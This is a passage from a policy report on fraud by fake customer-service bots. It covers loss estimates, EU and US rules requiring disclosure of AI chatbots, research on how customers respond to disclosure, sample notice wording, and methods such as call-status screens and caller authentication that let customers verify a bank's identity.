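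Even a correct figure for the money lost in scams that used bots would overstate the losses bots caused, because some of the victims would have lost just as much to a human caller.

The calculation is more useful for checking other people's claims. Suppose someone says that fake support bots cost Americans $10 billion in 2025. With a 14% reporting rate, bots would have to account for about two thirds of all the money lost to fake support. With a 50% rate, the claim is impossible, because losses in the whole category would total only $4.3 billion. Anyone making the claim should therefore have evidence that very little of the money is reported, or that bots already account for most of the losses.

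### Claims of rapid growth

Published estimates of AI fraud tend to have the same weakness. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimated that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, and that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". Dividing the FBI's reported total by 14% gives the larger number, and dividing the $893 million in complaints marked "AI Related" by 14% gives very nearly the smaller one. The estimate therefore counts any complaint marked "AI Related" as AI-enabled fraud and assumes that victims report such fraud as often as other online crime. The $148 billion also already includes the $6.3 billion, because the FBI applies the label to complaints that it has already counted under a crime type.

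BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says in a foreword to UK Finance's report that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose 62% in 2025 and phishing attempts 140%. UK Finance's own count of authorised payment fraud rose only 7%. Both could be right, because BioCatch counts attempts and UK Finance counts cases in which someone lost money. For example, if attempts rose from 100 to 162 and successes from 10 to 10.7, the success rate would fall from 10% to 6.6%. Better detection could also increase the number of recorded attempts without any change in what criminals do.

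The foreword attributes the rise to social engineering, especially purchase, investment and romance scams, and does not estimate how much of it involved AI. It forecasts that "agentic AI" is likely to be the next thing to multiply criminals' reach, but gives no date or amount, so the forecast cannot be proved wrong.

A sudden jump can be real and barely change a year's total. The 1,700% jump in bank impersonation attacks that Uri Rivner described happened on one day, so it added only 17 ordinary days' worth of attacks, less than 5% of a year's total.

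In official US data, reported losses to all fraud rose about 25% in 2025, and losses to impostors rose nearly 20%. Losses to fake businesses rose more slowly, by about 15% at most, which is hard to reconcile with a surge in fake support services. Part of the overall rise can be explained without AI. The FTC told Congress that more people were reporting losses of $100,000 or more. It also attributed part of a 40% rise in reports of fake government bodies to texts about unpaid road tolls, which criminals can send in bulk without a chatbot.

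Forecasts also depend heavily on the starting year. Among people aged 60 and over, the losses the FBI recorded from tech and customer support fraud rose 67% in 2024, and projecting that rate forward would have produced an alarming forecast. In 2025 losses rose 6%, though complaints rose 27%.

In Britain, by contrast, losses to people posing as the police or a bank have fallen every year since 2021, from £137.3 million to £55.5 million. The number of cases has fallen by about 80%, though the average loss has roughly doubled. UK Finance attributes the decline to public warnings and to messages that appear while a customer is making a payment. Criminals who target British customers have the same AI tools as those who target Americans, so AI alone can't be driving the American rise.

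Some of that fraud may have moved to remote purchases. UK Finance reports that criminals are tricking customers into giving up one-time codes and using them to buy things online or to add the card to a digital wallet. Remote purchase fraud cases rose 13% to a record number in 2025, with an average loss of £132. Bots that collect codes would produce this pattern of many small thefts, so remote purchase fraud is the place to start looking for them in the British data. Text messages and stolen card databases would produce it too, so the pattern alone can't show how much of the fraud involves bots.

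Forecasts of AI fraud can't be properly tested yet because the FBI's AI label has existed for only one year. The 2026 report will allow the first comparison, but even then people may mention AI more often because they have heard more about it.

### Records a company should keep

A company doesn't need a national total to estimate its own losses, but it does need better records than these. The bank Lloyds (2026) shows the benefit of detail. Its impersonation cases fell 3% in the year to June 2026, but cases involving a fake tax authority rose 63% and those involving a fake Amazon rose 27%. For each incident a customer reports, including those with no loss, a company should record:

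- **The contact channel**, such as a chat window, phone call, text message or social media account, and whether the customer thought a person or a machine was on the other end. "Not sure" should be one of the answers. The company should also ask for screenshots, messages or recordings, which are better evidence than the customer's impression.
- **The first point of contact**, which is often somewhere else. Alex Rivlin's call to a fake cruise helpline, for example, began with an AI-written search summary. A company that records only "phone" would not know to check its search results.
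- **What the customer disclosed**, such as a password, one-time code or card number. Staff should record the type of information and never the information itself.
- **The amount lost**, before any refund, with the recovered amount listed separately. The record should also state whether the customer made the payment or the criminal did, since banks put the two in different categories.

The dates of the first contact and the report are worth adding, because a scam that begins in one year may not be recorded until the next.

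A company with two independent lists of fraud cases can also estimate how many cases are on neither list. Suppose customers called a bank to report 120 cases, and its investigators found 80 by tracing accounts that received stolen money. If 30 cases are on both lists, customers reported 37.5% of the cases the investigators found. If customers reported the same share of all cases, there were about 320 in total. The bank knows of 170, so it has probably missed about 150. The estimate is too low if the investigators found some cases only because customers called, so the second list should exclude those cases.

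The bank can use the same records to estimate the bots' share instead of guessing it. If it has transcripts or recordings for 60 cases, and 12 involve a bot, the estimated share is 20%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 32%. This holds only if the 60 cases are typical of the rest. Chats may leave transcripts more often than calls leave recordings, so the bank should estimate the share separately for each channel.

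## Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Many fraud victims will answer "not sure" when a company asks whether they dealt with a person or a machine. Companies can at least remove that doubt about their own bots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI disclosure for almost every customer-service bot that runs on a language model, and several US states have their own rules.

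### Who has to disclose in the European Union

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets this duty. They came out on 20 July, 13 days before the duty took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

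A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into use under its own name or trademark. If Ruth's bank builds its bot in-house, the bank is the provider. It also becomes a provider if it retrains a supplier's bot with its own data and launches the result under its own name. If it uses a supplier's finished product unchanged, the supplier is the provider and must make sure customers learn they are talking to AI, whoever runs the bot.

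That division is less clear when a bank buys an unchanged product and puts only its own name on it. The bank should probably assume the duty is its own. At the least, its contract should settle who writes the notice and bar either side from switching it off. Ticketmaster and Inbenta each thought the other was responsible for keeping the payment page safe, and a disclosure notice could easily be left out for the same reason.

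Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their bots there, so an American airline has to tell its French customers too. Other cases are closer to the line:

- **Scripted bots.** The Commission excludes simple rule-based replies from its definition of an AI system, so a bot that only offers a menu and prepared answers may fall outside the duty. One that uses a language model to work out what the customer wants, and then picks a prepared answer, is harder to place. Disclosing costs little, so the company might as well do it.
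- **Human agents who use AI.** An agent who reads, corrects and sends a reply that AI has drafted is the one talking to the customer, and no notice is necessary. But a company cannot escape the duty merely because a person could step in. If one agent watches 20 chats while a bot writes all the replies, customers should get the notice.
- **Email and phone.** The duty covers any two-way exchange, including one question and one answer.

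### When and how to tell people

Customers must be told that they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest, and the Commission expects a notice at the start of each new session. One prominent notice is likely to be enough in most cases, but the Commission thinks riskier ones will probably need reminders. Its examples include financial advice, insurance and complaints handling, which make up a good part of what a bank's bot does. The bot must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

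The company can choose the form of the notice as long as it is clear, easy to distinguish from its surroundings and accessible to people with disabilities. For chat, the Commission suggests a plain label or a first message, with a permanent badge where the risks justify one. For voice, it suggests a spoken statement at the beginning and does not accept a tone or chime alone. It also warns against overusing notices, because people stop noticing banners they see everywhere.

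The article makes an exception where it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that the other party is AI. The Commission interprets this as covering only cases where almost no doubt remains, and points out that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one. A company cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities, can reach the bot.

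A customer-service bot can hardly ever qualify for this exception. The Commission lists help-desk chatbots among its examples of systems that do not qualify. An assistant used only by trained bank staff could qualify, but the same software would need a notice once the bank opened it to customers. A second exception, for systems that the law authorises for detecting and investigating crime, does not cover a bank's public fraud-reporting line.

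Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rule up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. A bank with €2 billion in turnover risks up to €60 million, while a shop with €10 million risks up to €300,000. When setting a fine, regulators have to weigh how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rule can complain to the regulator.

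The EU's duty to tell customers they are talking to a machine has applied to older bots since August, with no grace period. Some existing systems have until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in the content they generate. A company that has put off its chat notices because it thought the December date covered them is in breach.

### Saying on whose behalf an AI agent acts

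The Commission goes further for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings, handling correspondence or buying things. Their providers must design them to disclose that they are artificial and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission says this is because people need to know where an action comes from, who authorised it and who is accountable for the result.

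The second half of the Commission's reading, that companies should also disclose the principal (the person or company the AI acts for), stretches the article, which requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) describes the reading as "decisively agentic" and presents both halves as requirements. A regulator might struggle to fine a company that disclosed the AI but not the principal, and a court could reject the addition altogether. Still, a company can comply by adding one short phrase, so it has little reason to wait for a ruling.

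It is also unclear which customer-service bots count as agents. A bot that explains a fee probably doesn't, while one that unblocks cards or changes phone numbers probably does. In a chat inside the bank's own app, the bank's name is already on the screen. The statement matters more in three other situations:

- The bot calls or writes to the customer first, so there is no app or website around it to show whom it works for.
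- A contractor runs the contact centre for several companies. Its bot should name the company whose customer is on the line, since the contractor's name would mean nothing to her.
- The customer sends an AI agent of her own to deal with the bank. That agent should say that it acts for Ruth, which tells the bank whose account is involved.

In the last situation, the bank has learned only what the agent claims. The man who bought Ruth's date of birth could also use an agent that says it acts for Ruth. The Commission seems aware of this problem, since it suggests that agents identify themselves verifiably where feasible, for example with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets. Checking those credentials is a separate task from disclosure.

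### State laws in the US

The US has no single equivalent of Article 50(1). State lawmakers introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Existing laws differ in which businesses they cover and in when and how they require disclosure, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026).

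California passed the first bot disclosure law, which took effect in 2019. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sway their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Because the law requires intent to deceive, it largely doesn't cover an ordinary support bot that answers questions and sells nothing.

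A much broader Californian law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not present their customer-service chatbots as human. If a reasonable person is likely to take a chatbot for a human, the business must also tell customers that it is a bot, in the medium they are using, so a website notice would not cover a voice bot on the phone.

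AB 1609 also requires a business, during its regular hours, to let customers ask for a human agent in a simple way, such as a spoken request or a menu choice. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. After that, no single wait should exceed 15 minutes, and the total wait should not exceed an hour. An earlier version of the bill required businesses to provide a person within five minutes.

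A business that sells online and has a customer-service phone line must post the number clearly on its website. Lawmakers were thinking about frustrated customers, but the rule should also keep some people from calling an impostor's number.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If a court treated each misleading chat as a separate violation, a business could owe nearly $10 million for 1,000 chats. The law excuses businesses during outages and emergencies, and it exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing.

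A trade union representing communications workers sponsored the bill, and bankers' and technology associations opposed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) began its summary by claiming that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". InternetWorks, an opponent, objected that the bill treated a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace alike. The final text partly addresses that objection by excluding services that have a free version.

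Other states have lighter rules. Since September 2025, Maine has required companies to disclose that a chatbot is not a person if a reasonable consumer could think it is. The law does not specify when or how often, as *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* notes. Utah requires suppliers that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it if the customer asks. The state amended this rule in 2025, and MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* calls it "reactive". Colorado's original AI law would have required disclosure to consumers generally, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law about automated decisions, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Best Law Firms' *State AI Regulation Continues to Tighten in Utah, Iowa, Connecticut and Colorado*.

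Many newer state laws concern companion bots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. According to the law firm ZwillGen, six states require a reminder every three hours for all users, and Connecticut and Washington require operators to take steps to stop the bot from claiming to be human. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* compares 12 of these laws, and all except Hawaii's make exceptions for bots that businesses use for other purposes. A company should check that its service bot fits the exception, especially if the bot has a personality and remembers earlier chats.

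### Federal rules on AI voices

The main federal rule for phone calls comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks. On 8 February 2024 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the law on automated calls. Companies therefore need a person's consent before calling with an AI voice, and written consent if they are calling to sell something, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *TCPA unsolicited robocall ban now includes AI generated voices* (2024). The call must also identify the business responsible for it, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains.

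The ruling applies to calls that a company places. If Ruth rings her bank and an AI voice answers, no consent rule applies because she made the call. The ruling also does not require the company to say that the voice is AI. The FCC proposed such a requirement later in 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) but does not appear to have adopted it by December 2026.

Congress has considered a wider rule, the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, which would require contact centres to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and, on request, to transfer the call to a person in the US. It was still a bill in March 2026, when the FCC described it in a proposal about foreign call centres.

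The consent rule was challenged in autumn 2026, when the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political groups make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial voices before the November elections (Swenson, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). On 20 October an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to rule on the request (EconoTimes, *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes*, 2026). Even if the FCC had granted the request, a bank would still have needed consent, because the petition concerned political calls.

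| Rule | What it covers | What the company must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | Disclose AI by the first interaction | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| California, 2019 law | Bots that deceive people online to make a sale or sway a vote | Disclose the bot to avoid liability | In force |
| California, AB 1609 | Service bots of businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Disclose if people are likely to be misled, and offer a person | Begins 1 January 2027 |
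| Maine | Chatbots that a consumer could take for a person | Disclose, at no set time | In force since September 2025 |
| Utah | Generative AI in consumer transactions | Disclose if the customer asks | In force, amended in 2025 |
| FCC ruling | Calls a company places with an AI voice | Get consent first and identify the business | In force since February 2024 |
| FCC proposal | AI-generated calls | Disclose AI during the call | Apparently not adopted |

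Each US rule therefore tends to cover only half of what the European Commission asks of AI agents. State chatbot laws require companies to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and federal call rules require them to name the business. A company that operates in several places will find it easiest to do both everywhere, at the start of every conversation.

### What disclosure does to customers

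Some companies would prefer not to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, because disclosure can reduce sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), the best-known experiment on the subject, was a field study that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human agent or a voice bot. The bot sold as much as proficient agents and four times as much as inexperienced ones when it did not reveal what it was, but purchases fell by nearly 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call.

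If 10 customers in 100 would have bought without being told about the bot, only about two would have bought after being told. Customers who knew kept the call short and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as capable. Disclosing later in the call reduced these effects, but companies can no longer do this in the EU, where they must tell customers by the first interaction.

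The size of that fall probably doesn't carry over to today's support chats. The calls were unsolicited, and learning that the caller is a bot gives someone who doesn't want a sales call an easy excuse to hang up. Ruth has a reason to stay in the chat because her card is blocked. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less badly in the experiment, and people have gained much more experience since 2019. Still, the experiment measured purchases rather than opinions, which is rare in this research.

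Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt studied customer service more directly in experiments published from 2020 onward. Participants read about or saw a service chat, then reported their trust and whether they would stay with the company. In *Trust Me, I'm a Bot*, disclosing that the agent was a bot reduced customers' trust when the issue was critical to them, which made them less likely to stay. When the bot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more likely to stay. A plausible reason is that people expect less of a machine, or blame the company less for its mistakes.

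This is awkward for a bank, because a blocked card is a critical issue and the bank cannot know at the start of a chat whether its bot will fail. But the bank has to disclose anyway, so it needs to know how to do it well. In another of their papers, *Resolving the Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma*, Mozafari and colleagues found that telling customers only that they were talking to a bot reduced trust, but that adding information about the bot's expertise or its weaknesses offset the loss. Participants were responding to imagined situations, and a customer with real money at stake may act differently.

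More recent experiments use language models, though not in companies' customer service. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received sympathetic replies written by a language model. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The replies themselves were no better or worse, so the label caused the difference. A bank might conclude that it should send a bereaved customer to a person early, since a kind message will probably comfort her less if she knows it came from a bot.

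Knowing that they are talking to a machine does not seem to be enough to make people careful. Most people in Zhan and colleagues' experiment gave a chatbot personal data even though they knew it was a chatbot. In another experiment, warning labels hardly reduced the influence of flattering chatbots. Neither experiment compared plainly saying "this is AI" with saying nothing, so this evidence is indirect.

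These findings fit together if disclosure mainly affects whether people want the conversation at all. People would then end a sales call they did not ask for, but carry on much as before in a chat they chose. This is only a guess, but a company could test it with its own customers where the law still allows a choice of wording. It could compare a notice that only says it is a bot with one that adds what the bot can and cannot do, and measure how many people ask for a person, solve their problem or give up.

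### Sample wording

Mozafari and colleagues' findings support telling customers that they are talking to a machine and what its limits are, and the law requires a notice that customers can't easily miss. Ruth's bank, here called Example Bank, could adapt the following wording once it has moved its one-time codes out of the chat.

| Situation | Wording |
|---|---|
| Chat opens | "This is Example Bank's AI assistant, not a person. It can help with cards, fees and payments, but it can't decide disputes. Type 'agent' at any time to reach our staff." |
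| Customer phones the bank | "Hello, this is Example Bank. You are speaking to an AI system, not a person. To reach a member of staff, say 'agent' at any time." |
| Bank phones the customer | "This is an AI system calling for Example Bank about your card. We won't ask for a password or code. You can hang up and find this message in your app." |
| Customer asks whether it is human | "No, this is an AI system that works for Example Bank. Would you like to speak to a person?" |
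| Person takes over | "You are now chatting with Maria, a member of our staff. She can read this conversation, so you don't need to start again." |
| No one is free | "Our staff can't join within 15 minutes. You can keep waiting or choose a time for a call tomorrow. The appointment will appear in your app." |
| Chat returns to the bot | "Maria has left the chat. You are back with Example Bank's AI assistant." |

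The phone greeting has 26 words and takes about ten seconds to say. Most of it is information the customer needs anyway, though it may seem long to a company that counts call times. The greeting starts with the company's name so that the caller knows she has reached the right place. She can say "agent" at any point instead of waiting for a menu. That word is confusing now that companies use it for software, so a bank could use "person" instead.

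The messages that mark a handover from bot to person matter as much as the opening message. If the customer can't tell when a person has joined, she may dismiss the human agent's advice because she thinks it comes from the bot, or trust the bot's advice because she thinks it comes from a person. A customer who expects a callback from her bank is also easier to fool. Showing the appointment in the app helps, as long as no one else can see the time.

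The opening notice, like identity checks, should come from ordinary code, because a language model told to introduce itself will usually do so but might be distracted by a customer's first message. The answer to "are you human?" is harder to write into code because people ask the question in so many ways, so testers should try it in every language the bot supports, including with jokes, anger and typing errors. If 300 tests produce no false answer, the true rate is probably below 1%, but at a large bank that could still mean many misled customers.

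### Common failures

The European Commission lists several notices that are not enough on their own. The other failures follow from the duties already described.

- **The notice is in the terms and conditions.** Hardly anyone reads them before starting a chat.
- **The bot calls itself an "assistant".** Human staff are assistants too, so the word needs "AI" in front of it and preferably "not a person" after it.
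- **The website says that its services use AI.** A customer can't tell from this whether the particular reply in front of her came from a machine.
- **The notice describes the technology.** "This system uses LLMs" means nothing to most people, who may not know that the abbreviation stands for large language models.
- **The bot has a human name and photograph.** A small label saying "AI" has to compete with a smiling face. The Commission warns against human-like representations that may mislead people, and a company that wants to name its bot could use a name nobody would give a child.
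- **The notice arrives after the questions.** If the chat asks for a name and account number before it reveals the bot, the customer has already disclosed them without knowing.
- **The company copies the chat's notice to the phone line and forgets the callback.** An outgoing call is a new conversation, possibly with someone else in the household, and needs its own notice.
- **The bot discloses honestly and then hides the exit.** Someone who types "agent" and gets three more suggested articles has not reached a person.

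A company can find most of these problems by having someone outside the team use the bot on a phone, first with the sound off and then with the screen off, and asking them afterwards what they thought they were talking to.

### What a notice can't prove

An impostor can copy every word in the table above, so a disclosure notice does not prove whom a bot speaks for, even if it names the company. For example, the fake "Gemini" bot that Malwarebytes examined presented itself as an AI assistant but falsely claimed to belong to Google.

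Criminals also ignore the duty when posing as a human suits them better. A bot that says it is "Maria from the fraud team" breaks Article 50(1), but a fine is unlikely to deter a gang that is already stealing money. The Commission counts reducing fraud and impersonation among the purposes of the transparency rules. The rules can prevent deception by companies that regulators can find, but expecting them to reduce fraud by spoofed bots seems optimistic.

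AI notices might even help impostors slightly. As more companies open their chats with one, customers will come to expect it, and an impostor who copies it will look more genuine than one who leaves it out. No experiment cited here tests this, but it is a good reason never to present an AI notice as a mark of safety. Telling customers that "our official assistant always identifies itself as AI" would teach them to trust an impostor who does the same.

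A notice that the customer is talking to a machine would not help against a compromised or deceived bot either, because it would still be true during the attack. Proving that the bot belongs to the company requires something the customer can check and an impostor can't copy.

A defender of disclosure can accept all of this and reply that disclosure mainly serves purposes other than stopping impostors, such as consent. EPIC, a US privacy group, told the FCC that people on a call should know when they are interacting with AI, and that calls with interactive AI should require their explicit consent. A customer may be willing to discuss a missed mortgage payment with a bank employee but not with software, or the other way round if she is embarrassed. She can choose only if she knows which one she is talking to. EPIC accepted that the risk varies with the call, since an automated reminder of a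 medical appointment is fairly harmless. This is an argument for short notices on such calls and fuller ones on calls about money.

Some customers in Luo and colleagues' experiment apparently bought only because they didn't know they were talking to a machine, so the sales lost to disclosure are not simply a cost. If talking to a machine mattered to those customers, the undisclosed bot took a decision away from them. The opposing view is that the bot was as good as the best human agents, so customers who hung up out of prejudice missed an offer they would have liked. Each view could be right about some customers, but the company is badly placed to judge which, because it profits if the second view is accepted.

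The second purpose is calibrated trust, and here the case for disclosure is weaker. The Commission says the duty helps people adjust their trust and avoid relying too much on AI. But a customer who learns only that she is talking to a machine doesn't know how reliable it is. She may distrust an accurate answer about a fee and still believe a wrong one about a refund. To calibrate her trust, she needs to know which tasks the bot gets wrong. That is why the sample notice says that the bot can't decide disputes, and why an answer about refunds should link to the actual terms.

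Customers also need a way to reach a person if they are to consent to using a bot. Article 50(1) requires companies to tell customers they are talking to a machine, but not to provide a person. California's AB 1609 will require both from large businesses, which makes it the better model for a new bot. A company can check whether its customers really have a choice by recording how many ask for a person after the notice, how long they wait and how many give up. If half of those who ask give up in the queue, the company is not giving them a workable alternative.

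## Proving to customers that the bot belongs to the company

Since an impostor can copy any announcement, a company must prove its identity through something the impostor doesn't control, such as the banking app already on Ruth's phone, the number printed on her card or a check by her phone company.

### Chat inside the logged-in app

The bank can do much to prove that the chat is its own by putting it inside its app, behind the login. If Ruth opens the app and logs in first, she reaches a chat window that only the bank can place there, so she doesn't have to judge a logo or a web address. Her login also helps the bank establish who she is.

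A customer can still be fooled if the app itself is fake. *Why Fraud in Bank Communications Has Been So Hard to Shake* (Nawrocki, 2025) reports that scammers have put fake apps in app stores. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, describes two malicious Android apps that government analysts examined in 2026. The apps came from a campaign that impersonated a local business. A bank can search app stores for its own name to find fakes, and print directions to the real app on its letters. Even a genuine app doesn't show customers whether its bot has been compromised.

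The bigger problem is customers who don't or can't use the app. According to Nawrocki, many customers don't use their bank's app because they find it uncomfortable or worry about its security. A customer who has lost her phone or forgotten her password can't log in either. She may need help most urgently, and to get it she needs to already have the company's phone number.

Monzo, a British bank that runs mainly through its app, promises never to call customers without first arranging the call in the app's chat. A Monzo customer can therefore treat any unexpected call in the bank's name as fake. A bank with many customers who don't use its app would struggle to keep that promise.

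### Call-status screens

Monzo also shows in its app whether it is on the phone to the customer at that moment. Burner (2024), in *Battling Impersonation Scams*, explains that the bank runs both its phone system and its app, so it can send the status of each call to the app. A customer who gets a suspicious call can open the app to check. If the bank isn't on the line, she sees a message to hang up and can report the call. If her phone is offline, she sees advice not to speak to anyone claiming to be from Monzo until she has reconnected.

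By March 2024, customers were sending about 700 reports of suspected fraud a month through the screen. The total had passed 18,000 by early 2026, according to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*. These are the bank's own counts, and they don't show how much money the screen saved or how many customers took a fake call without checking the screen.

Other banks' versions require different amounts of effort from the customer. Nationwide's app names the employee on the line. A Barclays customer can ask the caller to send a notification to her app. When a customer opens Revolut's app during a call, it shows whether Revolut is on the other end. In Singapore, the major retail banks send an app notification at the start of each call they make, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). An automatic notification takes the customer no effort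 when the call is genuine, but a frightened customer may not notice that none has arrived during a fake call.

Starling's home and payment screens show whether the bank is calling the customer, with messages such as "We aren't calling you", according to Finextra's *Starling Bank bids to curtail bank impersonation scams*. The payment screen seems the best place for this status. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported to Singapore's police, so many of them must have used a payment screen during the scam.

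An impostor whose call doesn't appear in the bank's app will probably say the screen is broken. Monzo tells customers to hang up on anyone who says so, because "The call status doesn't lie". A bank can promise this only if every genuine call appears in the app. Suppose Ruth's bank hires a contractor whose voice bot calls from a separate system. The app will show no call while the bot is talking to her, and sooner or later an employee will tell a worried customer to ignore the screen. The bank has to connect every outgoing caller, human or bot, to the app before it launches the feature.

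The display should also include who made the call. Otherwise a man could phone the contact centre pretending to be Ruth, and her screen might show "on a call with us" while an accomplice talks to her. If it read "You called us at 14:05", Ruth would know that someone else had made that call.

A company could do the same for chat. If Ruth's app listed any open conversation with the bank, she could check in a few seconds whether a chat window on a website was really the bank's. A shop without an app could list its recent messages and refunds on the customer's account page, so a customer falsely told that a refund was pending could see that there wasn't one.

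### Calling back on a known number

The oldest method is for the customer to hang up and call the company. This works because an impostor who fakes the company's number on an incoming call doesn't receive the calls people make to that number. In a July 2026 alert about bank impersonation, the FCC told Americans to call the number on their statement or card.

In the UK, customers of many banks can dial 159 to check a call that appeared to come from their bank. An automated message asks which bank they want, and staff there confirm whether the call was genuine. Which? lists HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander among the participants. People can remember a three-digit number, so they don't have to look for one in search results.

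Calling back fails as a check if the customer takes the number from the suspicious message, an advert or an AI-written summary. A long queue tempts customers to look for another number, as it did Marcia Hannon when she was rebooking flights. Some landlines can stay connected for a while if only one side hangs up, so calling from a second phone is safer.

The method also depends on the contact centre's records. If they don't include the marketing department's texts and the voice bot's calls, the agent who takes Ruth's call has to guess whether the company contacted her. The company can test this by having someone ring to ask about ten genuine messages and ten invented ones.

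### Caller-number authentication and branded calling

Phone networks can do some of the checking before the customer answers. The American system, called STIR/SHAKEN, has four steps, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) sets out:

1. The phone company that puts the call onto the network considers what it knows about its customer and the number.
2. It attaches a signed record with the number and a grade. An A means that it can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number. A B means that it can identify the customer but hasn't verified the link. A C means that the call came from elsewhere, for example from abroad.
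3. Any companies in between pass the record on unaltered.
4. The receiving phone company checks the signature and may send a sign, such as a green tick, to the customer's phone.

The phone company's signature on a call covers the caller's number but doesn't identify the organisation calling. Caller-number authentication can expose a fraudster who fakes the bank's number, but a fraudster who rents a number can get an A, the top grade, and then claim to be the bank. The phone company's customer may also be another phone company that resells the service, in which case the grade may apply to the reseller rather than the person speaking.

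Coverage is also patchy, partly because the system works only on internet-based networks. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on the firm's own phone-company customers, reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature that month and 33.8% with an A. The grades were somewhat informative, since 1.6% of A-grade calls were robocalls (automated calls), against 7.8% of C-grade calls. But the ten phone companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. TNS, which also sells call-protection services, reported in 2026 that confidence in A-grade calls was falling.

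Branded calling shows the caller's name and logo on the recipient's screen, and sometimes the reason for the call. With older American caller ID, the recipient's phone company looked up the name in databases that were often wrong and open to manipulation. Under a newer standard, Rich Call Data, the caller's own phone company supplies the name and has to vet it. A scammer could therefore still display a bank's name by using a phone company that vets poorly.

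Branded calling also stops helping once the customer answers, according to *BVI* (2026), a research proposal for verifying who is calling. An impostor only has to persuade the customer to pick up and can then improvise. A company should therefore treat branded calling as a way to get genuine calls answered, and pair it with a check that works during the call.

### The FCC's measures against impostor calls

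The US has tried to make these signs more reliable and impostor calls harder to place. In October 2025 the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* proposed requiring phone companies that signal an A grade to a customer's phone to send a verified name too. The proposal doesn't require anyone to signal the grade, so a phone company could comply by showing no tick.

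The 2026 proposals deal with phone companies that let impostors use their networks. In April the FCC sought comment on requiring these companies to verify and keep customers' identity details. In May it proposed stricter standards for the grades and a requirement that phone companies investigate the companies that send them calls and cut off likely sources of illegal ones. Its July proposal, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), would tighten entry to a register of more than 11,000 filings. A phone company may accept calls directly only from companies listed in the register. None of these proposals is binding until the FCC adopts final rules.

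In April the FCC also proposed a $4.5 million fine for a phone company that let through tens of thousands of fake bank calls. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC voted on 19 November to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers.

All this may reduce fake calls, but it doesn't let Ruth check the call she is on. Her bank should still ask its phone supplier, and the supplier of any voice bot, what grade their calls receive. A bot that calls from rented numbers could be getting a B without anyone at the bank knowing.

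### Registered text senders and reserved numbers

A text message can show a name instead of a number as its sender, and without controls anyone can use the name "Example Bank". A sender registry reserves each name for its owner. Singapore piloted one in August 2021 and expanded it the following March. Phone companies then blocked texts that misused a registered name, according to IMDA (2022), the country's media and telecoms regulator.

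Registration was voluntary at first. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) describes the compulsory scheme. Every organisation that sends texts under a name must register, and phones have labelled unregistered senders "Likely-SCAM" since 31 January 2023. In July 2024 the government put all its agencies' texts under one name, gov.sg. It has since sent 391 million messages under that name, and MDDI knows of no scam text that used it.

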